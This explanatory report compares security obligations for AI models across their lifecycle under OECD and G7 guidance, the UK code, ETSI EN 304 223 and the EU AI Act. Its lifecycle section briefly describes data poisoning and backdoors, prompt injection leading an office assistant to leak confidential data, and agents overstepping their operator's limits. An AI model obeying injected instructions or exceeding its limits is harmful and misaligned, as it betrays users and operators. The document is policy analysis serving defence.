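# Security obligations for AI models across their lifecycle: international guidance and binding law

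## What has to be secured, and which texts say so

Security obligations for AI models are duties to protect the models against theft, tampering and misuse, from the collection of training data to the model's withdrawal. Some are legal, but most are voluntary. They are set out in texts written by governments, international organisations and standards bodies. An early example is the *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) from the 38-member Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which the OECD describes as the first intergovernmental standard on AI. Nathalie Smuha observes in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council* that regulators around the world have mostly issued ethics guidelines and non-binding recommendations, while the European Union chose binding rules. The texts' requirements overlap a good deal, but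 the consequences for companies that ignore them differ far more.

### What a model consists of

A modern AI model is built around a very large set of numbers called weights. During training, a program shows the model many examples and adjusts the weights slightly each time, until the outputs come close to what the developers want. The weights are stored in files, and anyone who copies those files can run the model on other machines without the developer's consent and without the filters in the developer's own service. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download. The weights of these "open-weight" models do not need protection from theft, but they still need protection from tampering.

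Unlike ordinary software, a model gets its behaviour largely from data rather than from instructions a programmer wrote. The training data therefore has to be secured, because someone who alters it can alter the model's behaviour, and inspecting the source code will not reveal the change. The data may also be confidential. The code that trains and runs the model has to be secured too, and developers take much of it from outside suppliers.

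The system around the model consists of the servers, the interface through which customers reach the model (the API), the standing instructions that shape its answers (the system prompt), and the guardrails that limit its outputs. An AI agent, which carries out tasks over several steps, also has tools and often a memory. Some security duties cover only the model or only the system. Theft of the weights, for example, is a failure to protect the model, while an email account with needlessly broad permissions is a fault in the system. The EU's AI Act of 2024 covers both in one of its recitals, the explanatory paragraphs that accompany a European law. As it appears in Springlex's *Article 55 Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*, that recital lists weights, algorithms, servers and data sets as things to secure, and includes accidental leakage, unauthorised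 release and theft among the dangers.

### The lifecycle, and what can go wrong in it

The OECD divides the life of an AI system into seven phases: plan and design; collect and process data; build a model or adapt an existing one; test; deploy; operate and monitor; and retire. It adds that the phases often repeat and need not come in this order, and that an operator may decide to retire a system at any point while it is running.

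Other bodies divide the lifecycle differently. The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) acknowledges that international frameworks have no consistent view of the lifecycle and uses five phases: design, development, deployment, maintenance and end of life. The European standards body ETSI uses the same five. These differences are mostly a matter of labelling, but the word "deploy" causes confusion. The OECD's *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* (2026) points out that "deploy" in OECD texts means making a system available, whereas a "deployer" under the EU's AI Act is a body that uses one. A bank that buys a chatbot for its staff is therefore a deployer under the Act but a user in OECD terms.

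**Plan and design.** Mistakes at this stage cause harm later. For example, if a team connects the system to more data or tools than the job needs, every later error or attack can do more damage. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) therefore limits a system's permissions on other systems to what its function requires.

**Collect and process data.** In data poisoning, an attacker plants material that teaches the model a hidden or harmful behaviour. *Establishing the shared foundations for collective AI security*, a 2026 essay on the OECD's AI policy site, cites 2025 work by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute which found that as few as 250 malicious documents could be enough to put a backdoor (a hidden behaviour that a particular input sets off) into models of very different sizes. Many people had assumed that an attacker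 would need to control a large share of the data, so that larger datasets would be harder to poison. ETSI expects that developers will discover poisoned data only after training, if at all, so it insists on provenance, a record of where data came from and what was done to it.

**Build or adapt.** Once a model's weights exist, an outsider or a member of staff may copy them. A company that adapts someone else's model runs a different risk, because it inherits anything hidden in the original.

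**Test.** Testers can approve a model whose hidden behaviour appears only under conditions they never tried. Microsoft's AI Red Team has explored ways to detect backdoored models after training, but *Establishing the shared foundations for collective AI security* says the promising techniques are not yet reliable across all models and settings.

Once the model is **deployed**, outsiders can query it. Some may infer sensitive facts about the training data from its answers, a privacy attack that ETSI calls model inversion. Others may try to reverse engineer the model.

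**Operate and monitor.** The characteristic attack at this stage is prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in text that the model will read, and the model follows them against the wishes of its user or operator. For example, an AI office assistant asked to summarise a web page might instead disclose confidential information. Agents can do more damage, because one with access to payment tools can move money, and malicious content in an agent's memory can keep influencing it in later sessions. An agent may also exceed its task without an attacker. If it takes significant actions that breach its operator's limits, the event is a control incident.

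A retired model that stays accessible after its owner stops patching and monitoring it keeps its old weaknesses and may still reveal confidential data. ETSI requires developers and operators who decommission a model to securely delete the applicable data and configuration details. This does not remove copies of an open-weight model that other people have already downloaded.

Damage often appears several lifecycle phases after the mistake that caused it, and at a different company. A web page poisoned before training, for example, may cause harm years later in a product whose maker never saw the data. To address both the cause and the harm, a law or guidance document has to cover development as well as the firms that run the finished systems, since those firms are best placed to notice the harm.

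### The kinds of text

An intergovernmental recommendation is an agreement among states on aims, and the OECD chose this form for AI. According to the OECD, its Recommendations are not legally binding but represent a political commitment, and governments that adhere to them are expected to do their best to implement them. OECD Decisions, by contrast, bind every member that did not abstain, and international agreements concluded within the OECD framework bind their parties.

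Agency guidance is technical advice from public bodies, usually those that deal with attacks. One example is the *Guidelines for Secure AI System Development*, which the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published in November 2023 and 19 international partners endorsed.

A technical standard turns advice into numbered provisions that an assessor can check individually. Following it is voluntary unless a contract or a law requires it. In the EU, once the Official Journal cites a standard as harmonised, a company that follows it is presumed to comply with the law in question. The ETSI standard does not appear to have that status. The Estonian standards body's catalogue entry, EVS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), lists "None" under directives or regulations.

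The label "code of practice" is the most likely to mislead. The British code has no statute behind it. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary to sign, but it is based on the AI Act, and a company's commitments under it have legal consequences.

A statute binds the companies and people it covers, whether or not they agree to it. The AI Act, an EU regulation, binds them in the same way across the member states. A treaty binds the states that join it and generally binds companies only through laws those states then pass.

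The same wording can appear in more than one of these forms. Wired-Gov, a public-sector news service, traces the ETSI standard to two earlier texts, the British code and the guidelines from the NCSC and its American counterpart, CISA. It adds that the UK will now update the code to match the standard. The British code of January 2025 and the European Standard of December 2025 both use the words "Developers shall put proportionate protections in place" for cases where training data or weights could be confidential. The duty has a different standing in the European Standard, because ETSI gave national standards bodies until 30 September 2026 to publish or endorse that standard and to withdraw any national standard that conflicts with it.

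### Five questions about how binding a text is

Five questions indicate a text's force more reliably than its title or the firmness of its language: whom does it address, does it use "should" or "shall", what evidence does it require, who checks compliance, and what follows a breach? The British code and the AI Act's security duty for the most capable general-purpose models make a useful comparison because some of the answers are unexpected.

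The UK government's voluntary code applies much more widely than Article 55 of the AI Act. The code covers anyone who creates or adapts a model, builds one into an organisation's infrastructure, or controls the data, but excludes academics whose systems will never be used outside the laboratory. Article 55 covers only providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. The law presumes such risk when training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer, although the European Commission's *General purpose AI obligations under AI Act* notes that this threshold is under review. A hospital that builds a small diagnostic model for its own wards therefore falls under the British code but not Article 55, though other parts of the Act may apply to it.

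The British code and Article 55 of the EU AI Act both use "shall". In the British code the word marks a requirement "for the voluntary Code", and the law firm Burges Salmon's *The Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* concludes that an organisation may stay out, but must meet every "shall" if it opts in. Article 55 is binding, and in the copy of the Act kept by another law firm, Mishcon de Reya, it provides that providers shall ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. The word "adequate" makes this vaguer than the British code, which covers details such as cryptographic hashes, digital fingerprints that let a recipient check that a model component is authentic.

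The British code and the AI Act differ more sharply in the evidence they require. Under the British code, developers keep an audit trail of their models, datasets and prompts and document where public training data came from. These records are for the developer and its business partners, and the code gives no regulator the power to demand them. Under the AI Act, a provider can rely on an approved code of practice or a harmonised standard. If it follows neither, Article 55, as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, requires it to demonstrate alternative adequate means of compliance, which the Commission assesses. The Commission's AI Office can also request material including technical documentation, summaries of training data and reports on the model, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

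Organisations that follow the British code largely check their own compliance. The code recommends independent security testers but does not require them. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 11* explains that the Commission has exclusive power to supervise and enforce the rules for general-purpose models in the EU, and entrusts the work to the AI Office. When documents do not settle the matter, the AI Office may evaluate the model, and the Commission may appoint independent experts to do so, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 92 Power to Conduct Evaluations*.

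The British code carries no penalties, though companies must still comply with data-protection law and other statutes. A provider that intentionally or negligently breaches the AI Act can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or EUR 15 million, whichever is higher. The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the same ceiling for a provider that supplies misleading information or refuses access to a model for evaluation. When the Commission sets the amount, it must also take into account any voluntary commitments the provider made under a code of practice.

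The OECD's due diligence guidance falls between these two cases. It is voluntary, but it is based on guidelines for multinational enterprises that come with a complaints procedure. Any person or organisation can bring a case against a company before a National Contact Point, an office in each participating country. The office offers mediation or conciliation and must issue a final statement. It cannot fine anyone, so any pressure on the company comes from publicity and its own wish to settle.

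### Three approaches

The texts reflect three views of how security improves. Under the principles approach, states agree on general aims and leave each company to carry them out. Its appeal is durability, and the OECD says it wanted a standard flexible enough to last in a fast-moving field. Supporters of the standards approach think general aims achieve little until somebody turns them into specific provisions that can be checked. The UK government justified its code partly by saying that companies needed clarity about the baseline. Supporters of the legislative approach doubt both, because they think the companies that most need to change have the least reason to do so without a regulator and a penalty.

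Few governments hold only one of these views. According to *Responsible AI guidance compass for businesses*, all the OECD's members, 17 partner governments and the EU back the voluntary due diligence guidance, so the EU supports it alongside its own statute, the AI Act. The Act relies on codes of practice and standards to specify what words like "adequate" mean, and the UK wrote its voluntary code with the stated aim of turning it into an international standard. In practice, governments disagree less about which instruments to use than about which to rely on when a company does not want to comply.

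## Shared principles that companies apply themselves

The main example of the principles approach is the OECD's Recommendation on AI, which contains a single principle on security. In later texts, the OECD and the G7, a group of seven large industrial democracies, try to turn that principle into steps a company can take.

### The OECD Recommendation

The OECD's Council adopted the Recommendation in May 2019, and a month later the leaders of the G20 welcomed a set of AI principles drawn from it. The Recommendation has five principles for everyone involved with AI and five recommendations on national policy. Governments that adhere to it are expected to do their best to follow it. Companies have not signed it, but in a separate clause the Council "calls on" those who play an active role in a system's lifecycle, including companies, to apply the principles according to their roles.

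Sources differ on how many governments adhere to the OECD AI Principles. The OECD's *Evolving with innovation*, a 2024 post on its AI policy site, gives 47 jurisdictions, including the European Union. *The 2024 update to the OECD AI Principles* (Giardini and Fritz, 2024) gives 44, made up of 36 member countries and eight non-members. Both figures probably describe the same group, because the OECD now has 38 members, which with eight other countries and the EU makes 47. The lower figure seems to use an older membership count and leave out the EU.

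In principle 1.4, on security, the OECD says that AI systems should be robust, secure and safe throughout their entire lifecycle, so that they work properly and pose no unreasonable safety or security risk. This should hold in normal use, in foreseeable use or misuse, and in other adverse conditions, which would include an attack. In the second paragraph, the OECD says that people should have the means to override, repair or safely decommission systems that risk causing undue harm or behave in undesired ways. The third paragraph is about protecting the integrity of information and has little to do with securing a model.

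The principle is broad enough that a developer falls short of it by training on poisoned data or by leaving a retired model running without patches. But it does not mention weights or training data, or define "unreasonable", so two companies could guard similar weights very differently and both claim to follow it.

Much of the security-related wording is recent. In November 2023 the Council changed its definition of an AI system, partly to make clear that the Recommendation covers generative AI, and in May 2024 it revised the principles themselves. According to Giardini and Fritz, the 2024 revision added both the passage on overriding, repairing and decommissioning systems and the reference to security risks. The Council also asked for safeguards against misuse, under a different principle. It moved traceability and risk management from principle 1.4 to principle 1.5, on accountability.

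Giardini and Fritz sort 74 kinds of regulatory requirement, found in AI rules around the world, under the OECD's principles. When they adjusted for the revision, that last change raised accountability's share of the requirements to 32% and lowered the share under principle 1.4, although no country had changed its rules. Any count of how many laws reflect the OECD's security principle therefore depends partly on which duties the OECD places under that principle.

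### Due diligence as a method

The Council also told the OECD's Digital Policy Committee to write practical guidance. One result is the *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, which that committee and the Investment Committee approved in January 2026. It uses a method that the OECD had already applied to other industries, including the trade in minerals from conflict areas. Due diligence here means a company's continuing process of finding, preventing and accounting for the harm it is involved in. "Risk" means risk to people, society and the environment, so the theft of a model's weights matters because of the harm the thief might do to others with the model, regardless of what the company loses.

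The process has six steps, which a company carries out at the same time and repeats:

1. Write responsible conduct into policies and management systems. For security, this includes incident monitoring and a process for decommissioning systems safely.
2. Identify and assess possible harms. The OECD mentions model theft and internal misuse as risks to consider before deployment.
3. Stop, prevent or reduce those harms. Most of the security measures belong here.
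4. Track whether the measures work, for example through internal or third-party audits.
5. Publish information about the process, with due regard for commercial confidentiality and security.
6. Provide a remedy for people the company has harmed, or cooperate with others who provide one.

A company that cannot deal with every risk at once ranks the risks by likelihood and severity. Severity depends on how grave the harm is, how many people it affects and how fully it can be undone. A leak of model weights would be severe by the last measure, because nobody can recall the copies.

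The OECD addresses three groups of companies. The first supplies what AI development needs, such as data, code, cloud computing, hardware and money. The second designs, builds, tests, deploys or operates AI systems, and the third uses them in its own business. One company may belong to several groups, and what the OECD expects of it also depends on its size and on how closely it is involved in any harm.

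A cloud provider, for example, should find out which of its customers develop AI and ask those it has flagged as high-risk about their own precautions. Most of the OECD's examples are tasks for developers. A bank that uses the finished system should know where it uses it and examine the riskier uses more closely. If the bank builds the system into its own products, it could also run independent tests where technically feasible. This approach covers more parties than a rule for developers alone could, including investors, who can press a young company to make changes before it has a product.

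### How the OECD treats security

The OECD suggests considering four factors when assessing a model's security. The first is how much access an attacker might have, from "black box", with no knowledge of the model, to full information about the model and its training data. The second is when the attack might happen, for example during training or during inference, when the finished model is answering queries. The third is whether attackers are likely to be passive ("honest but curious") or actively malicious, and the fourth is whether the model relies on moving data across borders or on outsourced development.

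A company might sell access to a chatbot through an API and pay an outside firm to label its training data. Customers would have close to black-box access at inference, and might try to extract sensitive facts about the training data from the chatbot's answers. The labelling firm's employees could act during training, so the main worry there is poisoning. If the company published the weights, every attacker would start much closer to having full information about the model. Working through cases like these can help a team notice an attacker it had overlooked, but the OECD does not tie the results to any particular level of protection.

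The measures are in an eight-item list headed "Security, safety and robustness". The table paraphrases each item and lists what a company still has to decide.

| What the OECD lists | What it leaves open |
|---|---|
| Red teaming (staged attacks by testers) in different lifecycle phases, where the risk warrants it | Who attacks, in which phases, and how much risk is enough |
| Monitoring of behaviour, with arrangements for user feedback, override, incident response, recovery and decommissioning | What to record, and which behaviour should raise an alarm |
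| Ways to respond quickly to failures, including deactivation | How quickly, and on whose order |
| A robust programme to detect insider threats | Which staff it covers, and what makes it robust |
| Securing model weights | Against whom, and by what means |
| Monitoring of performance against agreed metrics | Which metrics, and who agrees them |
| Cybersecurity protections | Which protections, and for which parts of the system |
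| Monitoring for drift, the gradual change in a system's data or accuracy | How much drift calls for action |

Only the items on red teaming, insiders, weights and cybersecurity deal mainly with attackers. The others would belong in any reliability plan. The list omits data poisoning and prompt injection, although the OECD discusses poisoning where it explains how to assess data. The OECD presents all eight items as examples and says that not all of them will suit every situation. A developer could therefore do little to protect its weights and still claim to follow the guidance, if it could defend its priorities.

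The OECD points readers to more detail by opening each step with a table of related provisions in other frameworks. For the third step, these include ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, and the security tests in Singapore's AI Verify framework. The OECD warns that the tables do not establish equivalence, so a company cannot assume that meeting one framework satisfies another.

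The OECD gives more specific advice on preparing for problems after release. It says a response plan could define which scenarios call for correcting a deployed system and which signs should trigger action. The plan could name the members of the response team, including outside experts and staff from cybersecurity, AI development, legal and other departments, and specify which decisions each member makes. It could also set how much to automate, how far to share authority, and how binding the correction protocols are.

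If an AI office assistant starts sending confidential files to strangers on a Sunday, the engineer on duty would know from the company's response plan whether she may switch it off without waiting for a director. An outsider who saw the plan could check whether it covered each point, but could not easily check an item such as "securing model weights". The company still chooses what the plan contains, and it may decide that its own protocols do not bind it.

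The OECD recommends extensive testing before a suspended system returns to use, and a high bar for reinstating any model that has proved capable of causing harm. It accepts that recovery may be impossible in extreme cases.

### The G7 code and its reports

The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* dates from Japan's presidency in 2023. It is voluntary and builds on the OECD's principles, but it has a narrower audience and covers security controls in more detail. It sets out 11 actions for organisations that develop the most advanced systems.

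Action 6 covers physical security, cybersecurity and insider threats across the lifecycle. It lists weights, algorithms, servers and datasets as things to secure, and a recital of the EU's AI Act listed the same four the following year. Developers should keep and handle weights in an appropriately secure environment with limited access, to reduce the risk of unsanctioned release and unauthorised access. They should also assess cybersecurity risks, run a process for managing vulnerabilities and review their security measures regularly.

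The programme for detecting insider threats should be consistent with the protection a company gives its most valuable intellectual property and trade secrets. This standard is easier to apply than the OECD's "robust" because it gives staff something to compare with. But each company sets the standard itself, so one that guards its trade secrets carelessly could guard its weights carelessly too. On training data, the G7 concentrates on bias, privacy and intellectual property, and its action on data does not mention poisoning.

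The G7 promised from the start to look for ways to monitor the code. Brookings, an American think tank, describes the group's Trento Declaration of March 2024 as an OECD-supported step towards this. The OECD opened the resulting questionnaire to companies on 7 February 2025, according to its *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*. The first round produced 25 reports.

The first version of the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct* covered Action 6 in one question with five parts. Companies had to describe how they assessed cybersecurity risks, how they protected weights and other valuable assets, how they managed vulnerabilities and how often they reviewed their measures, and to say whether they had a programme for detecting insider threats. They could answer "no" to the last part, since the exercise collects descriptions and sets no pass mark.

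The OECD (2026) launched version 2.0 on 28 May 2026 after a pilot with organisations from seven countries. The new version separates model developers, application developers and deployers, so that each can focus on the questions relevant to its role. It also takes account of AI agents. The OECD simplified the form to attract smaller companies.

The OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* sets out rules that involve little checking of companies' reports. A company must answer every question, attest that its answers are true to the best of its knowledge, and report again at least every 12 months. OECD staff confirm that the company is based in an eligible jurisdiction, that no answer is missing and that its links work, but they do not verify the substance of the answers. The OECD then publishes the whole submission and lists the company, but says that listing a company does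 not endorse its practices or certify that it complies with the code.

The OECD may remove a company that reports late, ignores a request for more information, acts inconsistently with its own report, or knowingly supplies false information. OECD staff do not check the answers, so someone else would normally have to expose inconsistent conduct or false information.

The OECD tells companies to leave out confidential or proprietary data because it will publish their answers. This also makes security hard to judge, since readers would need details of how a developer guards its weights, which the developer cannot sensibly publish. The OECD can ask for supporting information in private, but it does not undertake to assess the answers against it. Because companies answer the same questions publicly and under their own names, others can still compare the answers with each other and with the companies'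 later conduct.

### The case for this approach

Governments with very different laws have agreed on these texts. Adherents to the OECD's principles include both the United States and the EU. Habuka and Socol de la Osa's *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process* calls the G7's wider package, which includes the code, a promising signal of international alignment. *Evolving with innovation*, an OECD paper that gives its authors' own views, argues that non-binding principles let each government adapt them to local conditions at a manageable pace. The G7's code also leaves room for each jurisdiction to take its own approach. A government can write the aims into a statute or ask companies to follow them voluntarily, and still work with countries that chose differently.

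The best evidence that such texts influence governments is the spread of the OECD's definition of an AI system. According to the OECD, the EU's AI Act, the Council of Europe's AI convention, the risk framework from the US standards institute NIST and the guide from the ASEAN countries all adopt the definition, refer to it or stay close to it. A company that operates in several places can therefore keep one inventory of its AI systems for most purposes. The shared definition is not evidence that these texts have led anyone to protect model weights better.

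General aims are also easier to keep current. When the OECD updated its definition in 2023, the Digital Policy Committee approved the draft on 16 October and the Council adopted it on 8 November. A broad principle often needs no amendment. The phrase "throughout their entire lifecycle" applies to AI agents as well as to the simpler systems of 2019. Detailed rules about particular attacks would have become outdated sooner.

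The OECD expects commercial pressure to help with enforcement, and says that corporate customers increasingly consider AI risk management when they buy. It gives no figures for that claim. For investors, it cites the World Benchmarking Alliance, which assesses large companies, on a campaign that began in 2022. Out of 150 companies, investors approached 44 that had no public AI principles. They helped bring about 14 new sets of principles, which raised the total to 47 of the 150. Outside pressure can evidently get companies to publish principles, but publishing them is much easier than isolating a model's weights or limiting who can access them.

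The G7 called on organisations to follow the actions in its code while governments develop "more enduring and/or detailed" approaches, so it did not present the code as a permanent substitute for regulation. On that view, voluntary principles give companies guidance during the years it takes to pass legislation.

### OECD Watch's criticism, and the complaints procedure

OECD Watch, a network of civil society organisations, commented on drafts of the due diligence guidance and was disappointed with the final text. It objects that the OECD did not list and illustrate the wide range of harms AI can do to human rights, workers, the environment and competition. It also says the OECD failed to highlight that governments use AI and that repressive ones may misuse it. It wanted the OECD to spell out where other AI laws and standards fall short, especially on consulting the people affected and providing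 remedies.

The OECD has a partial answer to the first objection. It chose a "risk-agnostic" approach so that the guidance would not become outdated, and it includes some worked cases, such as an employer that uses AI surveillance against union organisers. It also tells companies to consider staying out of countries where they cannot respect human rights, which partly addresses the point about governments. OECD Watch is largely right on the third objection. The OECD says that its method closes gaps in other frameworks on consultation and remedy, but readers have to find those gaps by comparing tables. The table on remedy, for instance, has no entry for the EU's AI Act.

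The first of these objections applies well to the security list, although none of them is about cybersecurity and OECD Watch does not criticize the guidance for being voluntary. The OECD kept its text durable by leaving out details, and a company that wants to do little can take advantage of that.

A defender of the principles approach can reply that companies face some scrutiny, because National Contact Points hear complaints under the OECD's guidelines for multinational enterprises. OECD Watch recommends that campaigners use the new guidance in such complaints. A complaint can go to the contact point in a country where the company is based or operates, and may concern its conduct anywhere in the world. A user in one country could therefore complain about a leak in another without finding a court that would hear the claim. The contact point can also compare what the company did with the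 reasonable conduct the guidance describes.

Besides mediating and issuing its final statement, the office can make recommendations. Participation is voluntary, so a company can refuse to negotiate, and the office cannot order it to improve its security or pay compensation. The OECD states that the governments' recommendation to observe the guidelines is separate from legal liability and enforcement.

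Security complaints would also be hard to argue. The eight measures are examples, so the complainant could not point to a breached requirement, and the company could reply that the OECD calls due diligence a standard of improvement rather than perfection. Victims may also not know they have grounds to complain. If a developer does not disclose that its weights were stolen, the people a thief later harms with the model may never learn where it came from.

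## Detailed guidance and technical standards

Under the standards approach, someone complaining about a company's security could name the exact provision the company breached. The main attempt to write such provisions for AI is ETSI's December 2025 standard, EN 304 223.

### From the 2023 guidelines to a European Standard

The NCSC, CISA and their partners divided the *Guidelines for Secure AI System Development* into four parts: secure design, secure development, secure deployment, and secure operation and maintenance. The guidelines are advice for engineering teams and contain no provisions for an assessor to check compliance against.

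In its 2024 *Call for Views on the Cyber Security of AI*, the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) proposed turning the guidelines into a voluntary code and then taking the code to an international standards body.

DSIT consulted on this plan from May to August 2024 and received 123 responses. According to NCSC's *AI Cyber Security Code of Practice and Technical Standard*, 80% of respondents supported the approach, 11% opposed it and 9% did not know. DSIT's *Government Response on Cyber Security for AI* records that most responses came from organisations, including industry associations. The figures suggest that the organisations most interested in such a code would accept it, which matters because the code is voluntary, but they do not show whether its provisions work.

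Respondents mainly asked for more guidance on implementing the code, so DSIT commissioned an implementation guide. It also added a thirteenth principle, on disposing of models and data. DSIT (2025) released the finished code on 31 January 2025 and said that ETSI would use it to develop the standard.

ETSI published its version, technical specification TS 104 223, in April 2025. Infosecurity Magazine's *ETSI Unveils New Baseline Requirements for Securing AI* (2025) said it seemed indistinguishable from the British code at first glance, and noted that ETSI had not mentioned the UK's role. ETSI then told the magazine that DSIT and the NCSC had written the "precursor guidance".

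Even in the later European Standard, ETSI left a reference to "the voluntary Code" in the definition of end-users.

The specification later became a European Standard. National standards organisations voted on the text in a procedure that ran from 8 September to 8 December 2025, and IDM's *Global Framework to Secure AI Systems* (2026) says the standard therefore carries more weight than the specification.

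### What EN 304 223 contains

ETSI sorts the 13 principles into five lifecycle phases and breaks them into 72 numbered provisions, the same number Infosecurity Magazine reported for the April specification. Of these, 49 contain at least one "shall", and the other 23 contain only "should".

| Phase | Principles | Provisions with "shall" | Provisions with only "should" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure design | 1. Raise awareness of threats; 2. Design for security; 3. Evaluate threats and manage risks; 4. Enable human responsibility | 18 | 8 |
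| Secure development | 5. Identify, track and protect assets; 6. Secure the infrastructure; 7. Secure the supply chain; 8. Document data, models and prompts; 9. Test and evaluate | 22 | 9 |
| Secure deployment | 10. Communicate with end-users and affected entities | 4 | 1 |
| Secure maintenance | 11. Supply updates, patches and mitigations; 12. Monitor the system's behaviour | 3 | 5 |
| Secure end of life | 13. Dispose of data and models properly | 2 | 0 |

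As with the British code, a company that claims to meet the standard must satisfy every "shall" provision that applies to it. "Should" provisions are recommendations, so a company can depart from them and still claim to meet the standard.

The distinction between requirements and recommendations matters most once a system is running, because maintenance is the only phase in which recommendations outnumber requirements. For example, ETSI requires operators to log what the system and its users do, but only recommends that they analyse the logs for anomalies and breaches, so an operator could conform without anyone reading the logs. The principle on human responsibility is weaker still, because four of its five provisions are recommendations and the other applies only where a company relies on human oversight to control a risk.

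Some requirements also leave companies a good deal of choice. Developers must supply security patches "where possible". Operators must apply controls to the risks they find, but they may take into account the cost and their own tolerance for risk. Sotiropoulos's *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice*, which DSIT commissioned, explains that the word "regularly" in the requirements can mean anything from continuously, for a high-risk system, to once a year.

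The standard has the same broad scope as the British code, including the exception for academic research. For most principles, ETSI names the groups mainly responsible, and it says that some provisions for developers are less applicable to open-source models. The standard covers protecting AI systems from attack. Sotiropoulos treats misuse of a working system, for example to produce misinformation, as out of scope, but notes that measures such as access controls and rate limits help against both attacks and misuse.

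ETSI gives prompt injection as one of the reasons AI needs its own security standard, but none of the standard's 72 provisions mentions it. The standard also never mentions AI agents. The text's age may explain these omissions, since no dated work in its reference list is later than 2024.

### One provision, from principle to evidence

Principle 8 concerns documentation. Under it, provision 5.2.4-1.2 requires developers to release cryptographic hashes for any model components they make available to others.

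A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a string of 256 ones and zeros. The same file always produces the same string, but changing a single weight produces a completely different one. There are 2^256 possible strings, or about 10^77, so an attacker cannot realistically make a tampered file with the same hash as the original.

One of the scenarios in the implementation guide has a mid-sized software company that takes an openly available model and trains it further to spot fraudulent payments. An assessor who wanted to know whether the original developer and this company had met their obligations could proceed as follows:

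1. Ask the developer for its inventory of assets, which provision 5.2.1-1 requires, and pick out the components it releases to others.
2. Check that the developer has published a hash for each of those components.
3. Download a component as a customer would, compute its hash and compare the two strings.
4. Ask the software company for a record showing that it made the same comparison before it started training, because provision 5.2.1-2 requires operators and developers to have ways of authenticating their assets.

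Two assessors who did this would almost certainly agree on the result, but they might disagree about the OECD's item on "securing model weights".

A matching hash proves only that the file is the one the developer released. If someone poisoned the model before its release, the poisoned file will still match. ETSI also doesn't specify a hash algorithm, so a developer could use one that attackers have learned to defeat and still satisfy the provision as written. A company that sells access only through an API releases no components to hash.

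An assessor would also have to improvise, at least in part. ETSI refers readers to a companion document, TS 104 216, for how to evaluate a system against the standard, but *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*, from the British technology trade association techUK, described that document as still in development in January 2026. Sotiropoulos deliberately left verification out of the implementation guide because standards bodies have their own process for it, although the guide can help a company draw up a test plan.

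### The case for detailed standards

*A view from ETSI TC SAI* (Cadzow, 2025) opens its case for AI security standards with AI systems that approve loans and diagnose illnesses without any clear rules on how secure they must be. Cadzow chairs the ETSI committee responsible for EN 304 223. Supporters of general principles would share his worry, but a standard also makes it possible to check whether a company has taken specific measures, such as publishing a policy for reporting vulnerabilities or testing a recovery plan.

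Standards help buyers set security terms in contracts. A local council that wants a chatbot to answer questions about planning applications probably has no staff who could write such terms, but it can require the supplier to conform to EN 304 223 and ask for evidence on the provisions that matter most to it. If the supplier doesn't comply, the council can claim breach of contract.

ETSI also wrote the standard so that it can spread along supply chains. Developers and operators must carry out due diligence on any outside provider they work with, and should ensure that the provider follows the standard too. Operators that rely on cloud services should have contracts that support compliance. If large buyers insisted on the standard, many of their suppliers would have to meet it and would have a reason to require it of their own suppliers.

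Committees can add detail in separate documents where a general text is too vague. Help Net Security's *ETSI sets security requirements for AI data centers and cloud platforms* (2026) describes TS 104 033, a specification for the computing platforms that host AI. The specification prohibits remote access to root-level accounts, which have unlimited control over a machine, and calls for isolation between customers who share the same AI chips. Engineers can test both requirements directly. ETSI (2026) has also announced TR 104 159, a report on generative AI with more prescriptive specifications where ETSI considers them necessary.

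A detailed standard can later become law. Britain published a voluntary code for internet-connected consumer devices in 2018, and ETSI turned it into a standard, EN 303 645. Australia then based compulsory rules for smart devices on that standard, and they took effect on 4 March 2026, according to IDM. Australian lawmakers could use existing technical requirements, which manufacturers had already had years to get used to. EN 304 223 has followed the same route so far, though no country is certain to make it compulsory.

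### Singapore, NIST and ISO

Other public bodies have produced comparable but looser guidance. Singapore's Cyber Security Agency issued its *Guidelines on Securing AI Systems* and a companion guide in October 2024, and Sotiropoulos lists both as further reading for organisations that follow the British code. The agency also organises its advice by lifecycle phase, but it tells organisations to start with a risk assessment and choose their measures accordingly. In October 2025 it released for public comment a draft addendum on AI agents, a subject that ETSI left out.

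In December 2025 NIST, the US standards institute, released a preliminary draft of a "Cyber AI Profile". It goes through the security outcomes in NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework, which is for organisations of every kind, and explains what AI changes about each. A company that already uses the framework can extend its existing programme instead of building another one for AI. The profile is meant for setting priorities, so it would be awkward to use as a pass-or-fail test.

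ISO/IEC 27090, which was still a draft in 2025, gives guidance on security threats to AI systems and failures in them. Organizations cannot be certified against such guidance as they can against ISO/IEC 27001, the general standard for managing information security. Of these texts, EN 304 223 is the easiest to use for holding a supplier to a specific requirement.

### Nobody has to comply

Compliance with EN 304 223 is voluntary even after a national standards body has adopted it, which is an obvious weakness. In January 2026 techUK reported that DSIT wanted to raise awareness of the standard and broaden its adoption. This suggests that few companies had adopted it by then, though techUK gave no figures.

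Pressure from buyers only partly solves the problem, and it probably works best on the companies that matter least. A small supplier will accept a council's terms to win the contract, but the developer of a leading model can offer everyone the same terms, and a customer who wants that model has little leverage to change them.

Courts and legislatures may have more influence. After the US and its allies published guidance on AI agents in spring 2026, National Law Review's *U.S. and Allies Release “Careful Adoption” Guidance for Agentic AI* (2026) predicted that such texts would shape companies' duties of care, the standard of conduct by which courts judge negligence. If so, a company that ignored a well-known standard would find it harder to argue that it had been careful. This is a forecast by lawyers, who cite no judgment in which a court has used guidance this way.

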